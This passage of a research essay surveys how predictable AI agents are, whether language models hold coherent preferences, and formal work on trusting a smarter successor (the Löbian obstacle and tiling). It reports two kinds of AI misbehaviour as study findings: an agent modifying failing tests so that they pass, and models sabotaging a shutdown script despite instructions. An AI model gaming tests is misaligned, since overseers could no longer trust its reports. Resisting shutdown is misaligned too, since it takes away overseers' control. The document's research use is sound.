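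Other readers replied that this forecast does come from the individual steps. Someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out that the ball will reach the bottom, without assuming that anything is steering it there. But the club player can't predict who will win from her odds for each of Deep Blue's moves, because she gives RandomBlue's moves the same odds. She also has to assume that Deep Blue is good at chess and trying to win.

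Obstacles also show the difference. If someone blocks the hole, the ball comes to rest somewhere else, but if someone closes a road, the driver takes another and still reaches the airport. The driver may even head away from the airport to get to a faster road, whereas, as one reader pointed out, water doesn't flow uphill a little in order to flow downhill a lot later.

The thermostat is a harder case. Another reader noted that if he sets one to 20°C, he can predict the room's temperature indefinitely but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. If he opens a window, the heating runs longer and the temperature recovers. He concluded that Kasparov, the driver and the thermostat are all control systems, which act on their circumstances to produce a fixed result, and that none of them is mysterious.

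An agent doesn't need to be intelligent for its outcomes to be predictable. A thermostat has a target temperature, responds correctly to the current temperature, and controls a heater strong enough to reach the target, so we can predict that the room will reach it. That prediction fails if the heater is too weak, such as a small heater in a large hall in January.

The thermostat's actions are hard to predict because the observer lacks facts about the weather and the people in the room. If she had a thermometer beside the sensor, she could predict every click of the switch. She can't predict Kasparov's move even though she can already see everything that matters on the board, because he is a far stronger player than she is.

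### A correct forecast can miss the harm

The thermostat also shows how a forecast based on a goal can go wrong. It keeps its sensor at 20°C, so if someone puts a lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. An observer who had watched it for years would have thought its goal was to keep the room at 20°C, because the sensor and the room had always been at the same temperature.

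Something similar happens when an AI agent satisfies the stated measure of success in a way its designers did not intend, which researchers call specification gaming. Programmers often run tests to judge whether an agent has repaired some software. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when to ask for help, classifies gaming the evaluation as a type of agent failure and gives the example of an agent that modifies the failing tests instead of fixing the code. An overseer who predicted that the tests would pass would be right, even though the software was still broken. If the agent were more capable, her prediction would be more reliable, but the software would be no more likely to work.

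Even the right measure of an outcome may leave out how the agent achieves it. The friend who gets Yudkowsky to the airport on time may have run red lights to do so. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which AI models had to work through a series of problems and were instructed to let themselves be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script and kept working. "It will finish the problems" would have been a good forecast of the outcome, but it would have left out the sabotage, which an overseer most needed to know about.

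Rajamanoharan and Nanda later found that most of the sabotage disappeared when the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models were resolving an ambiguity about their goal and had no settled aim of staying on. It also shows that a forecast of the outcome can depend heavily on one sentence in the instructions.

An overseer can make a separate forecast for each outcome she cares about, such as whether the agent will break the law or delete files. But the agent's skill helps her predict only the outcomes its goal covers. For example, if nothing in a driver's goal concerns red lights, she can't predict from his skill whether he will stop at them. For outcomes like this, she needs other evidence or a way to limit what the agent can do.

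### Whether language models have stable preferences

Stockfish's programmers know its goal because they wrote it. Most current AI agents run on language models, which get a task from the user but also have tendencies from their training that nobody wrote down. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether these tendencies are consistent enough with one another to describe as a goal.

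They assembled 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, many times over and with the order of the options swapped. From the answers, they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. Their method treats the value of outcome *x* as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ*<sub>x</sub> and variance *σ*<sub>x</sub>², so that the chance of a model preferring *x* to *y* is

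Φ((*μ*<sub>x</sub> − *μ*<sub>y</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>x</sub>² + *σ*<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The means work much like Elo ratings, with outcomes as the players. If a single set of values reproduces most of a model's choices, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. One test looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Preferences assigned at random would form a cycle in 25% of triples, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. Another test used open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option they valued most over 60% of the time, so an overseer who knew a model's values perfectly and always predicted its favourite would still have been wrong in up to 40% of cases.

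Some of the preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

Critics doubt that these answers reveal preferences. A model told to answer A or B must pick one even if it has no preference, and something trivial may then decide its choice. Graham and colleagues cite a study by Khan and colleagues in which GPT-4o, when given a neutral option, chose it in every comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended. When asked to state their preferences, the models gave such answers between 48.2% and 100% of the time.

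Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, took outcomes from the original study and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most appealing. They compared every version with 30 unrelated statements. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B, so its rate of choosing A should never fall as A gets better. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5% of the comparisons on average. The percentage did not rise steadily with model size. Among three versions of GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off, the smallest scored 25.3%, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%.

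This test is strict, because one small dip anywhere in the seven versions counts as a failure. Another of their results matters more for forecasting. They fitted a simple formula to 80% of the data and used it to rank the remaining trials by how likely the model was to choose A. Given one trial in which the model had chosen A and one in which it had not, the formula ranked the first higher about 92% of the time, compared with 66% when they shuffled the versions. The preferences were therefore regular enough to predict, even though they were too uneven to count as fully coherent. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) similarly found that the order of a model's preferences was fairly stable but their strength was not, and that this instability showed up only when the model was close to indifferent.

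In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test, in which 20 models chose between two tasks and then did the one they had chosen. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer cycles. Almost all the models preferred questions like the ones they wrote about when they could write freely, and they disliked making ethical judgements. The gap between the most and least popular kinds of question was typically over 600 Elo points, so an overseer could predict a choice between those two kinds about 97% of the time.

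But a model can have a predictable preference for an outcome without working to bring it about. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) estimated the preferences of seven models and predicted new choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work was the best. Other AI models judged the results without knowing which outcome had been offered.

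| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model liked, against one it disliked | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort, against no appeal | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome, against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and the second shows that the models could do better work when the prompt urged them to. Some choices follow preferences more closely. Zhou and Ackerman report that *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance.

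This is a problem for forecasts that rely on a model's preferences in the same way as on the friend's wish to reach the airport. They assume that the agent will use its skill to get what it prefers, and there was no sign of that in the writing experiment. For now, an overseer has better reason to treat the assigned task as the goal, since the models did respond to clear instructions about it.

### Whether models fail consistently

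An agent with a stable goal that differs from the assigned one should fail in the same direction each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how far models' errors have this consistency. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0% if the model always makes the same mistakes, and it approaches 100% if the model's average answer is almost right and its individual answers scatter around that average.

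To illustrate this with the ten-move game, we score each correct move as 1 and each wrong move as 0, then measure the squared distance from a perfect score, as the researchers did for coding tests. The table gives the average per move and adds a specialist who always gets the seventh move wrong and the others right.

| Player | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
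| Coin-flipper | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% | 0.1% |
| Expert | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 99% | 90.4% |
| Specialist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The measure shows how predictable a player's mistakes are, regardless of how many there are. An observer who had studied the specialist could predict exactly where it would go wrong, while the expert's few mistakes could come anywhere.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires. In every setting, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had about the same accuracy but less consistent errors.

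The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or slightly less consistent errors on the hardest ones. Hägele and colleagues call the effect of length their most robust finding and the relationship with intelligence inconsistent. They nevertheless suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

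The blogger RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that this doesn't follow. A model could have almost no error and still score close to 100% on error-incoherence, as the expert in the table does. Such a model might pursue a harmful goal very effectively. A member of the research team replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. Another commenter pointed out that randomising is the best strategy in some games. A good poker player, for example, bluffs unpredictably and still wins over an evening.

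There is also a dispute about whether an attempt's length itself causes the inconsistency. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for some questions, a long argument could support more of the possible wrong answers than a short one could. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers regardless of the model. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't rule this out.

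Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. They also asked models 175 short, clear questions 20 times each, chosen because they were unlikely to leave a model indifferent. Across the 20 repetitions, leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic took an average of only 1.06 incompatible positions per question. This is good evidence that these models don't change their views at random between conversations, but the experiment didn't test whether they stay consistent over hundreds of actions.

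*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied longer tasks and found that agents across 11 model families sometimes failed tasks they were capable of because they drifted from the sequence of steps that usually worked. The drift built up gradually rather than coming from a single early mistake. An overseer who predicted the result from such an agent's skill at individual steps would be overconfident, just as it would be a mistake to expect an expert who wins 90% of ten-move games to win 90% of 100-move games.

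Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several of a model's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. But an overseer can't average an agent's actions if the first one can't be undone, such as sending money.

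## Trusting a smarter successor from its design

Handing control to a more capable agent is another action that may be impossible to undo, and the overseer who decides on it may itself be an AI. Suppose a company's purchasing agent has written a better purchasing agent, its successor, and could let the successor take over the company's accounts. Researchers call the first agent the parent. Because the parent has the successor's code, it can try to prove in advance how any agent with that code will behave.

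The parent can't do this by checking every case, because if each order contains 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10³⁰ possible orders. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a more basic reason, Vinge's Principle: if the parent could work out every action in advance, the successor would not be smarter. They compare a military drone with an artificial general. Engineers can use existing methods to prove that the drone obeys its rules of engagement, but a general running a whole war has to come up with strategies that nobody expected.

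Vingean reflection is the task of reasoning reliably about a smarter agent without first working out its actions. The reference entry *Vingean reflection* says that a parent should talk about its successor's actions "only inside of quantifiers", which are phrases such as "for every". The parent may argue that "for every invoice, the successor will pay only if it has proved that paying is safe", but not that "the successor will refuse invoice 4,071". The parent then has the same Vingean uncertainty about its successor as the club player has about Stockfish, except that the parent wants a proof.

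A strong hunch might be enough for one handover, but small risks add up over many, as they did for the expert in long games. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a longer paper on the subject by Fallenstein and Soares, gives a similar reason for studying the problem. If an agent improves itself until it far surpasses people, the result depends on how well the first version reasoned about the later ones.

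### The approval rule

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, work through the problem for an agent with two main parts. A suggester proposes actions, each with a proof that the action is acceptable, and a verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it takes a safe fallback action. For the purchasing agent, the fallback could be to pass the invoice to a human. The suggester can be both very capable and untrustworthy, because the verifier blocks any proposal without a valid proof.

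Let *T* be the proof system that the verifier accepts, meaning its axioms and rules of inference. Let *o* be what the agent observes, *a* the proposed action, *f*(*o*) the fallback action, and EU the expected utility, which is the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The approval rule is:

take action *a* only if *T* proves that EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *f*(*o*)).

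Installing a successor is an action too, so it has to pass the same rule. Suppose the successor has the same design as the parent but a better suggester, and its verifier accepts proofs in a system *T*′. The parent would like to argue as follows:

1. The successor's code ensures that, whatever it observes, it will either use its fallback or take an action that *T*′ proves to be at least as good.
2. If *T*′ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
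3. So whatever the successor does will be at least as good as using its fallback.
4. Installing the successor and then always using its fallback would be at least as good as the parent's own fallback.
5. So installing the successor passes the approval rule.

The parent can establish the first step by reading the code. The fourth is an assumption about the world, and an easy one to meet if both agents' fallback is to pass the invoice to a human. The second step causes the trouble. The parent can't just take it for granted, because the verifier accepts only what *T* proves. Writing ⊢ for "proves" and □ for "there is a proof in *T*′ that", the parent needs

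*T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*

for every claim *φ* of the form "this action is at least as good as the fallback".

The natural choice is to give the successor the parent's own proof system, so that *T*′ = *T*. The parent already acts on whatever *T* proves, so it seems to have no reason to object to another agent doing the same.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved a theorem that rules this choice out. *Math for AI safety* (2026) states it for Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and it also holds for the stronger systems that mathematicians normally use. In symbols, with □ now meaning "there is a proof in *T* that":

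if *T* ⊢ □*φ* → *φ*, then *T* ⊢ *φ*.

In words, *T* can prove "if *φ* has a proof, then *φ* is true" only when it can prove *φ* itself.

Suppose *φ* is the claim that paying this invoice twice is at least as good as passing it to a human. The parent needs to prove only that if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true. By Löb's theorem, if *T* proves this conditional, it also proves *φ*. The same argument applies to every other action, so the verifier would approve anything. As Fallenstein and Soares put it, *T* would have proved that the fallback is the worst of all possible policies.

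The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself: "If *L* has a proof in *T*, then *φ* is true."

1. Suppose *T* proves □*φ* → *φ*.
2. If *L* has a proof, *T* can also prove that *L* has a proof, since checking a proof is a routine calculation. Combining this with *L* itself gives a proof of *φ*. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves □*L* → □*φ*.
3. From the first two steps, *T* proves □*L* → *φ*.
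4. But □*L* → *φ* is what *L* states, so *T* has now proved *L*.
5. *T* can check that proof, so it proves □*L*. With step 3, it proves *φ*.

If *φ* is a contradiction such as 0 = 1, then "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" means that *T* is consistent, or never proves a contradiction. Löb's theorem then implies Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

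In 2013, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the resulting problem for self-modifying agents, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle. The parent could not use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself, so the obstacle doesn't mean anything is wrong with the successor.

This distinguishes the Löbian obstacle from limits that apply to every program, such as Rice's theorem. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends such limits to the checking of proposed self-modifications. A cautious parent can work within those limits by rejecting any modification it can't prove safe. But the Löbian obstacle makes it reject the modifications that ought to be easiest to approve.

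### What each generation loses

The designers may be confident that everything *T* proves is true, and they could add this to the parent's axioms. The parent would then use a stronger system than *T*, and could approve a successor that uses *T* but not one that uses the stronger system.

Let *T*₀ be Peano Arithmetic. Let *T*₁ be *T*₀ with added axioms stating that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and let *T*₂ add the same axioms about *T*₁. A parent that starts with *T*₂ can have two generations of descendants.

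| Generation | Proof system | Systems it can approve in a successor | Can prove that the hydra always dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | *T*₂ | *T*₁ or *T*₀ | Yes |
| Second | *T*₁ | *T*₀ | Yes |
| Third | *T*₀ | None of these | No |

The last column refers to a mathematical game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra, a branching monster that keeps growing new ones. The player eventually kills the hydra whatever moves she makes. *T*₀ can prove this for hydras of any particular height, but not for all hydras. *T*₁ can prove it for all of them because it has the axiom that those separate proofs are all reliable. So the third agent has lost the ability to approve a successor, and its verifier will also reject some correct arguments that the first agent's would have accepted, even though the third agent may search much faster.

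Fallenstein and Soares give the example of an agent that starts with *T*₇, built on standard set theory, and can rewrite itself only seven times. Starting with a higher-numbered system allows more rewrites, but still a finite number. Logicians can define a system stronger than every one in the infinite series *T*₀, *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on, but an agent using it must give its successor one particular system from the series. If that system is *T*₁₀₀₀, only 1,000 further rewrites are possible.

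### Agents that trust themselves too much

Suppose the designers built an agent that trusts its successor's reasoning as completely as its own. Fallenstein and Soares show what could go wrong with an example about a button. The agent's goal is for the button to be pressed at some point, no matter when. At each moment it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice again.

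The agent reasons that if it waits, its future self will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway, so it is fine to wait. It reasons the same way at every later moment and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. It depends only on the agent having enough trust in its successor's reasoning, not on the details of formal logic. An agent that uses ordinary set theory can't justify waiting, so it presses the button. For this reason, Fallenstein and Soares describe the Löbian obstacle as how set theory solves the procrastination paradox.

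Another proposal, widening the approval rule, fails because it approves every action, including the most dangerous ones. Under the wider rule, an action is acceptable if it is safe *or* if *T* proves that it is acceptable. The parent then no longer needs to show that a proof of safety guarantees safety. But *T* can prove, directly from this definition, that an action is acceptable if *T* proves it is. By Löb's theorem, *T* therefore proves that every action is acceptable.

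The obstacle also affects an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement. Fallenstein and Soares find that it can't approve a new version of itself that uses the same proof system. It may also be unable to prove that any change is better than carrying on unchanged. If its proof system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might accept any proposal, and by luck it might accept the best possible one. The machine can't rule this out because it can't prove that its proof system is consistent.

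### Repairs and their costs

A chain of weaker and weaker systems must run out, so an obvious alternative is an infinite ascending chain, in which *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, *T*₁ trusts *T*₂, and so on. The simplest version fails because *T*₀ can prove that each of its own proofs has a matching proof in *T*₁. Since *T*₀ trusts *T*₁, it ends up trusting itself, and Löb's theorem applies again.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff blocked this by adding a condition to the trust at each level. *T*₀ can check the condition for any particular level but can't prove that it holds at all of them. In their example, the condition for level *n* is that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in a much stronger theory, such as standard set theory. This works, but *T*₀ also proves that the condition fails at some level, so an agent using *T*₀ would believe that set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any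 mathematician thinks.

Fallenstein found an ascending chain of proof systems that prove only true statements. Each system proves that the next is correct, but only about claims that a finite calculation would refute if they were false. "The AI never destroys the world" is such a claim in a computable environment, because if it were false, simulating the environment up to some particular time would show the AI destroying the world. Fallenstein and Soares show that a parent agent can use this chain to approve an unlimited series of rewrites, provided that rewards are computable and that rewards far in the future count for less and less.

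A technique called parametric polymorphism gives the parent and the successor the same system, which contains an unknown whole number *k*. When the successor proves something about *k*, the parent may conclude the same thing about *k* − 1, as long as *k* is above zero. The designers know that *k* can be as large as they like, so any number of successive agents can trust their successors, but the agent can't prove that *k* can be this large. It is unclear what *k* would mean to a real agent or why the agent should believe anything about it. *Vingean Reflection*, an essay on open problems, accepts that parametric polymorphism and two related techniques avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox. It notes that researchers were still dissatisfied and suggests that they had not explained clearly enough what else they wanted.

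Researchers have done practical work on one of those related techniques, model polymorphism. In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) put the principle "if *φ* is provable, then *φ*" into HOL4, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They had to assume that a large cardinal exists, which is a kind of infinity so big that the usual axioms can't prove its existence. Extending the method to model polymorphism requires assuming an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. Many mathematicians are comfortable with such assumptions, but it is strange for a purchasing agent's safety to depend on them.

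The logic itself could also change. Löb's theorem relies on three assumptions about proof, which many models of knowledge and belief share:

- An agent that believes *A*, and believes that *A* implies *B*, also believes *B*.
- An agent that believes *A* believes that it believes *A*.
- An agent believes whatever its logic can prove.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics in game theory, computer science and philosophy become inconsistent once agents can form sentences about their own beliefs. It proposes two logics that avoid this inconsistency. Any such logic has to weaken one of the three assumptions or restrict which sentences an agent can form, so the agent will sometimes be unable to draw a conclusion that seems obvious.

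The most conventional repair is never to replace the verifier. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes software that can modify itself only when the modification comes with a proof. A language model can suggest the changes, and a small trusted program checks the proofs. This is close to Fallenstein and Soares's design, with a language model as the suggester. The obstacle doesn't arise as long as the checker stays fixed, because the system doesn't have to prove that the checker is reliable. The people who wrote the checker have to judge that. But the system can't use this method to approve a better checker, and someone must state the safety property precisely enough to prove it. That is feasible for "never send money to an unlisted account" and much harder for "never make a deal the company would regret".

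### Why some researchers moved to probabilities

Abram Demski, who has long worked on these problems, no longer pursues the Löbian approach. A reader of *Seeking Collaborators*, his late 2024 invitation to work with him on related theorems, asked how important the Löbian obstacle was. Demski replied that results based on probabilities looked strong enough and needed less suspicious-looking tricks. He also thought maximising expected value describes agents better than searching for proofs does. And he would rather prove that a whole system has certain safety properties, under reasonable assumptions, than have the system prove that each action is safe.

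Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, so an agent that is 99% sure of its successor's conclusions has not accepted the principle that leads to disaster. But using probabilities does not guarantee safety. Fallenstein and Soares report that a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and colleagues suffers from the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

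Probabilistic agents also need a way to form beliefs about themselves. Logicians had long had tools for this, which probability theory lacked until Jessica Taylor, Christiano and Fallenstein introduced reflective oracles. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program could. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output of any program, including programs that consult the oracle. Turing's trick of writing a program that asks what it will output and then does the opposite doesn't cause a contradiction, because the oracle answers at random in borderline cases.

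With a reflective oracle, the purchasing agent could look up what its successor would do with each order. Demski objects that this leaves the problem of Vingean reflection untouched, because the problem is how to trust a successor when you can't foresee everything it will do. A reflective oracle is in effect a copy of the successor that always finishes its computation first, and no real computer could provide that for every program.

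### Logical induction

A more realistic parent has the same computational uncertainty about its successor's choices that the club player has about the best move in a chess position. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who knows how a machine is built also knows everything that follows from its design. Soares and Fallenstein's counterexample is a box containing a complicated chain of ramps and levers. Someone may know every part of it and still not know which of two chutes a ball will come out of.

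*Logical Induction* (Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. A logical inductor sets its probabilities like prices in a betting market, where the traders are simple programs that look for patterns in the prices to exploit. No efficient trader can be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept giving 50% to a series of statements that an easy test showed to be true, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying them, so the prices must eventually rise.

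The paper shows that a logical inductor trusts its own later beliefs. If it supposes that it will give a statement a probability above 80% after much more computation, then on that supposition it gives the statement a probability of at least about 80% now. The result doesn't require it to work out in advance what it will conclude or how. This is a form of Vingean reflection about beliefs, and Löb's theorem doesn't rule it out because the inductor's trust is approximate.

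The result falls short of what the purchasing agent needs in three ways. It holds only in the limit, as the inductor runs for longer and longer, so it guarantees nothing about tonight. It applies to a later stage of the same process, but the successor may have a different design. It also covers only the inductor's beliefs, so a separate theory must explain how to act on them.

### The tiling theorem

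Researchers say a design tiles if an agent with that design would choose to keep the design's important features when it could change them, so that the features repeat from one version to the next like tiles on a floor. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) similarly defines one agent as trusting another if it would not prefer to modify the other agent when given the chance. The two can be the same agent at different times.

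Many ordinary designs don't tile, meaning that an agent with such a design would not always choose to keep it. Demski and colleagues give an example in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid the $10 on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay has an expected gain of $45, compared with nothing for an agent that would refuse. After the coin lands heads, though, paying only loses the agent $10, and the two most popular decision theories recommend refusing. An agent that followed either theory would therefore want to rewrite itself before the toss so that it would pay.

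Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. One of its two versions, UDT 1.1, chooses a single plan covering every possible situation. Demski and colleagues easily prove that an agent using it never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that its rewards depend only on its behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. They find this unsatisfying because the agent makes no later decisions that it would need to trust, and because no powerful agent could plan for everything at once.

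UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, so it has to guess at choices it hasn't yet worked out, and it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with no memory of its first choice. Two greens earn $10, two reds earn $5, and one of each earns nothing. If it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that it will press red the other time, it will press red this time. Such an agent would have good reason to rewrite itself, so a tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 must exclude such cases.

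| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other choice, and what it fixes is not another self-modification |
| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing itself to make a choice is worth the same to the agent as making that choice freely |
| Faith in joint argmax | When it leaves one of two choices to its own calculation of the best pair, the agent expects to do at least as well as if it had named the best pair itself |
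| Action coordination | The agent is certain that its best choice in one situation also belongs to the best pair of choices |
| Knowledge of decision procedure | The agent is certain that it uses UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose |

The proof compares the value of rewiring with the value of not rewiring. Suppose the purchasing agent can rewire itself today to reject a certain order tomorrow. By fairness, this is worth the same as only pretending to rewire itself and then rejecting the order anyway. That can't be worth more than the best pair of choices for today and tomorrow. By the last three assumptions, the agent expects to do at least that well if it picks the best ordinary action today and leaves tomorrow's choice to its usual procedure. So it never strictly prefers to rewire itself, though it may be indifferent.

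This argument is consistent with the quantifier rule, because the agent relies on how it will choose, not on what it will choose. But faith in joint argmax is a strong assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle". The limit on self-modification is also severe, because replacing an agent with a successor changes far more than one choice.

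How far the result extends is an open question. A commenter on *In defense of open minded UDT* suspects that UDT would generally choose to become something else. The theorem can't settle whether that's true, because it assumes away coordination problems.

A second paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), relaxes the first paper's assumption that only some actions modify the agent and that these always work as intended. Here the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its later reasoning. This is more realistic, since a real agent might damage itself by installing a faulty update or running untrusted code. Demski regards it as an incremental improvement.

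Tiling would not make an agent safe by itself, because an agent with harmful goals could keep them just as reliably. Even a goal that looks good may not be enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* describes how an agent whose goals never change can still decline in true performance when it improves itself according to an imperfect measure of success. The purchasing agent might approve a long series of successors, each better at lowering recorded costs, while the quality of the purchases falls.

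### Dropping logical omniscience

The tiling theorem assumes a kind of omniscience, since the agent must know how good its calculations will turn out to be before it has done them. Logical induction is a natural candidate to replace this assumption, but it doesn't fit UDT well. UDT relies on what the agent would have committed to at the start, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. UDT also needs probabilities for the states of belief the agent might be in, but a full description of an inductor's beliefs is longer than any statement the inductor has yet considered. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that deals with this size problem, but Demski and colleagues say that other problems remain.

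*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* lists conditions under which an expected-utility maximiser would tile in any environment. A logical inductor meets some of these conditions in the limit. The paper's author warned that the proof might have serious problems and asked readers to attack it.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends the theorem of Demski and colleagues to an agent that can misjudge the value of its own future choices. If it misjudges that value by at most *ε*, self-modification can look better than the best ordinary action by at most *ε*. The paper also argues that if the agent learns from repeated decisions, its average error shrinks towards zero.

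An agent's average error can approach zero even if it never stops making serious errors. An agent that made a disastrous choice in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on would make only seven in its first million rounds. That error rate might be acceptable for pricing stationery, but one disastrous handover could be enough to lose control of the accounts.

The result also needs either an assumption about how the agent's choices in different situations are related or a commitment by the agent to explore. Exploration is a poor way to learn about handovers. As Demski and colleagues point out, an agent can't learn how good a permanent change to itself is, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

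### Does any of this apply to neural networks?

In late 2025 a researcher in the same field argued on the forum LessWrong that computational uncertainty is no longer a bottleneck for AI safety. Interest in tiling grew out of the idea that powerful AI would arise from a fairly short, understandable program repeatedly rewriting its own code. Today's systems instead consist of up to trillions of numbers that nobody knows how to edit by hand. An AI trying to build a better successor would probably train a new network and face the same problem that human engineers face now.

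On this view, uncertainty about a neural network is technically computational but behaves like ordinary scientific uncertainty. The objection compares it to the uncertainty of a neuroscientist trying to predict a person's next words from a detailed brain recording. Her computer is too slow to use all the data in time, so she works from a rough summary. In practice, she is no worse off than if her instruments had recorded only the summary, and she needs no new theory of probability in either case. With a neural network, anyone can run it on a particular input to see what it does. People are instead uncertain about which inputs it will meet and what kind of network a given training process will produce, and they can investigate both by experiment.

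According to the objection, researchers should therefore work on understanding training. If people align the first AI engineer that surpasses them, it can use similar methods on its own successor. If they fail, it is better that the engineer doesn't know how to build a self-rewriting successor that keeps its goals.

This is a strong argument against treating the Löbian obstacle as urgent. An AI that trains and tests its successor never needs to prove that the successor's proofs are reliable. But testing a network on chosen inputs has the same weakness as running a copy of an agent that works in the open world, because the overseer can't collect future inputs, such as next week's emails from suppliers, beforehand. She also can't assume that a behaviour that didn't appear in her tests won't appear in the successor's later work.

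Demski's case for tiling applies even if AI systems don't rewrite their own code. He argues that if an AI would remove its safeguards given the chance, the people running it are effectively in a fight with it, because they must make sure it never gets that chance. This makes it useful to know which safeguards an agent would want to keep. In the discussion below *Seeking Collaborators*, one reply adds that when nobody understands the algorithm a network has learned, it can't be ruled out that the algorithm contains something with its own views on self-improvement.

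The definition of trust also covers a human's trust in an AI, which matters more to Demski. A person trusts an AI in this sense if, knowing how it was built, she would not want to change its decisions. The theorems are meant to identify what would justify that trust. Testing can show her that an AI has behaved well so far, but she needs a further assumption to conclude that it will keep doing so when it is more capable or in a new situation. Demski wants those assumptions stated and connected in an argument that others can check.

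Demski concedes to his critics that tiling results will probably take a long time to offer engineers advice that isn't obvious. He can also imagine researchers completely solving the problem of computational uncertainty without learning much about when people should trust AI. The critic finds Demski's general line of argument plausible but doubts that it identifies the bottleneck.

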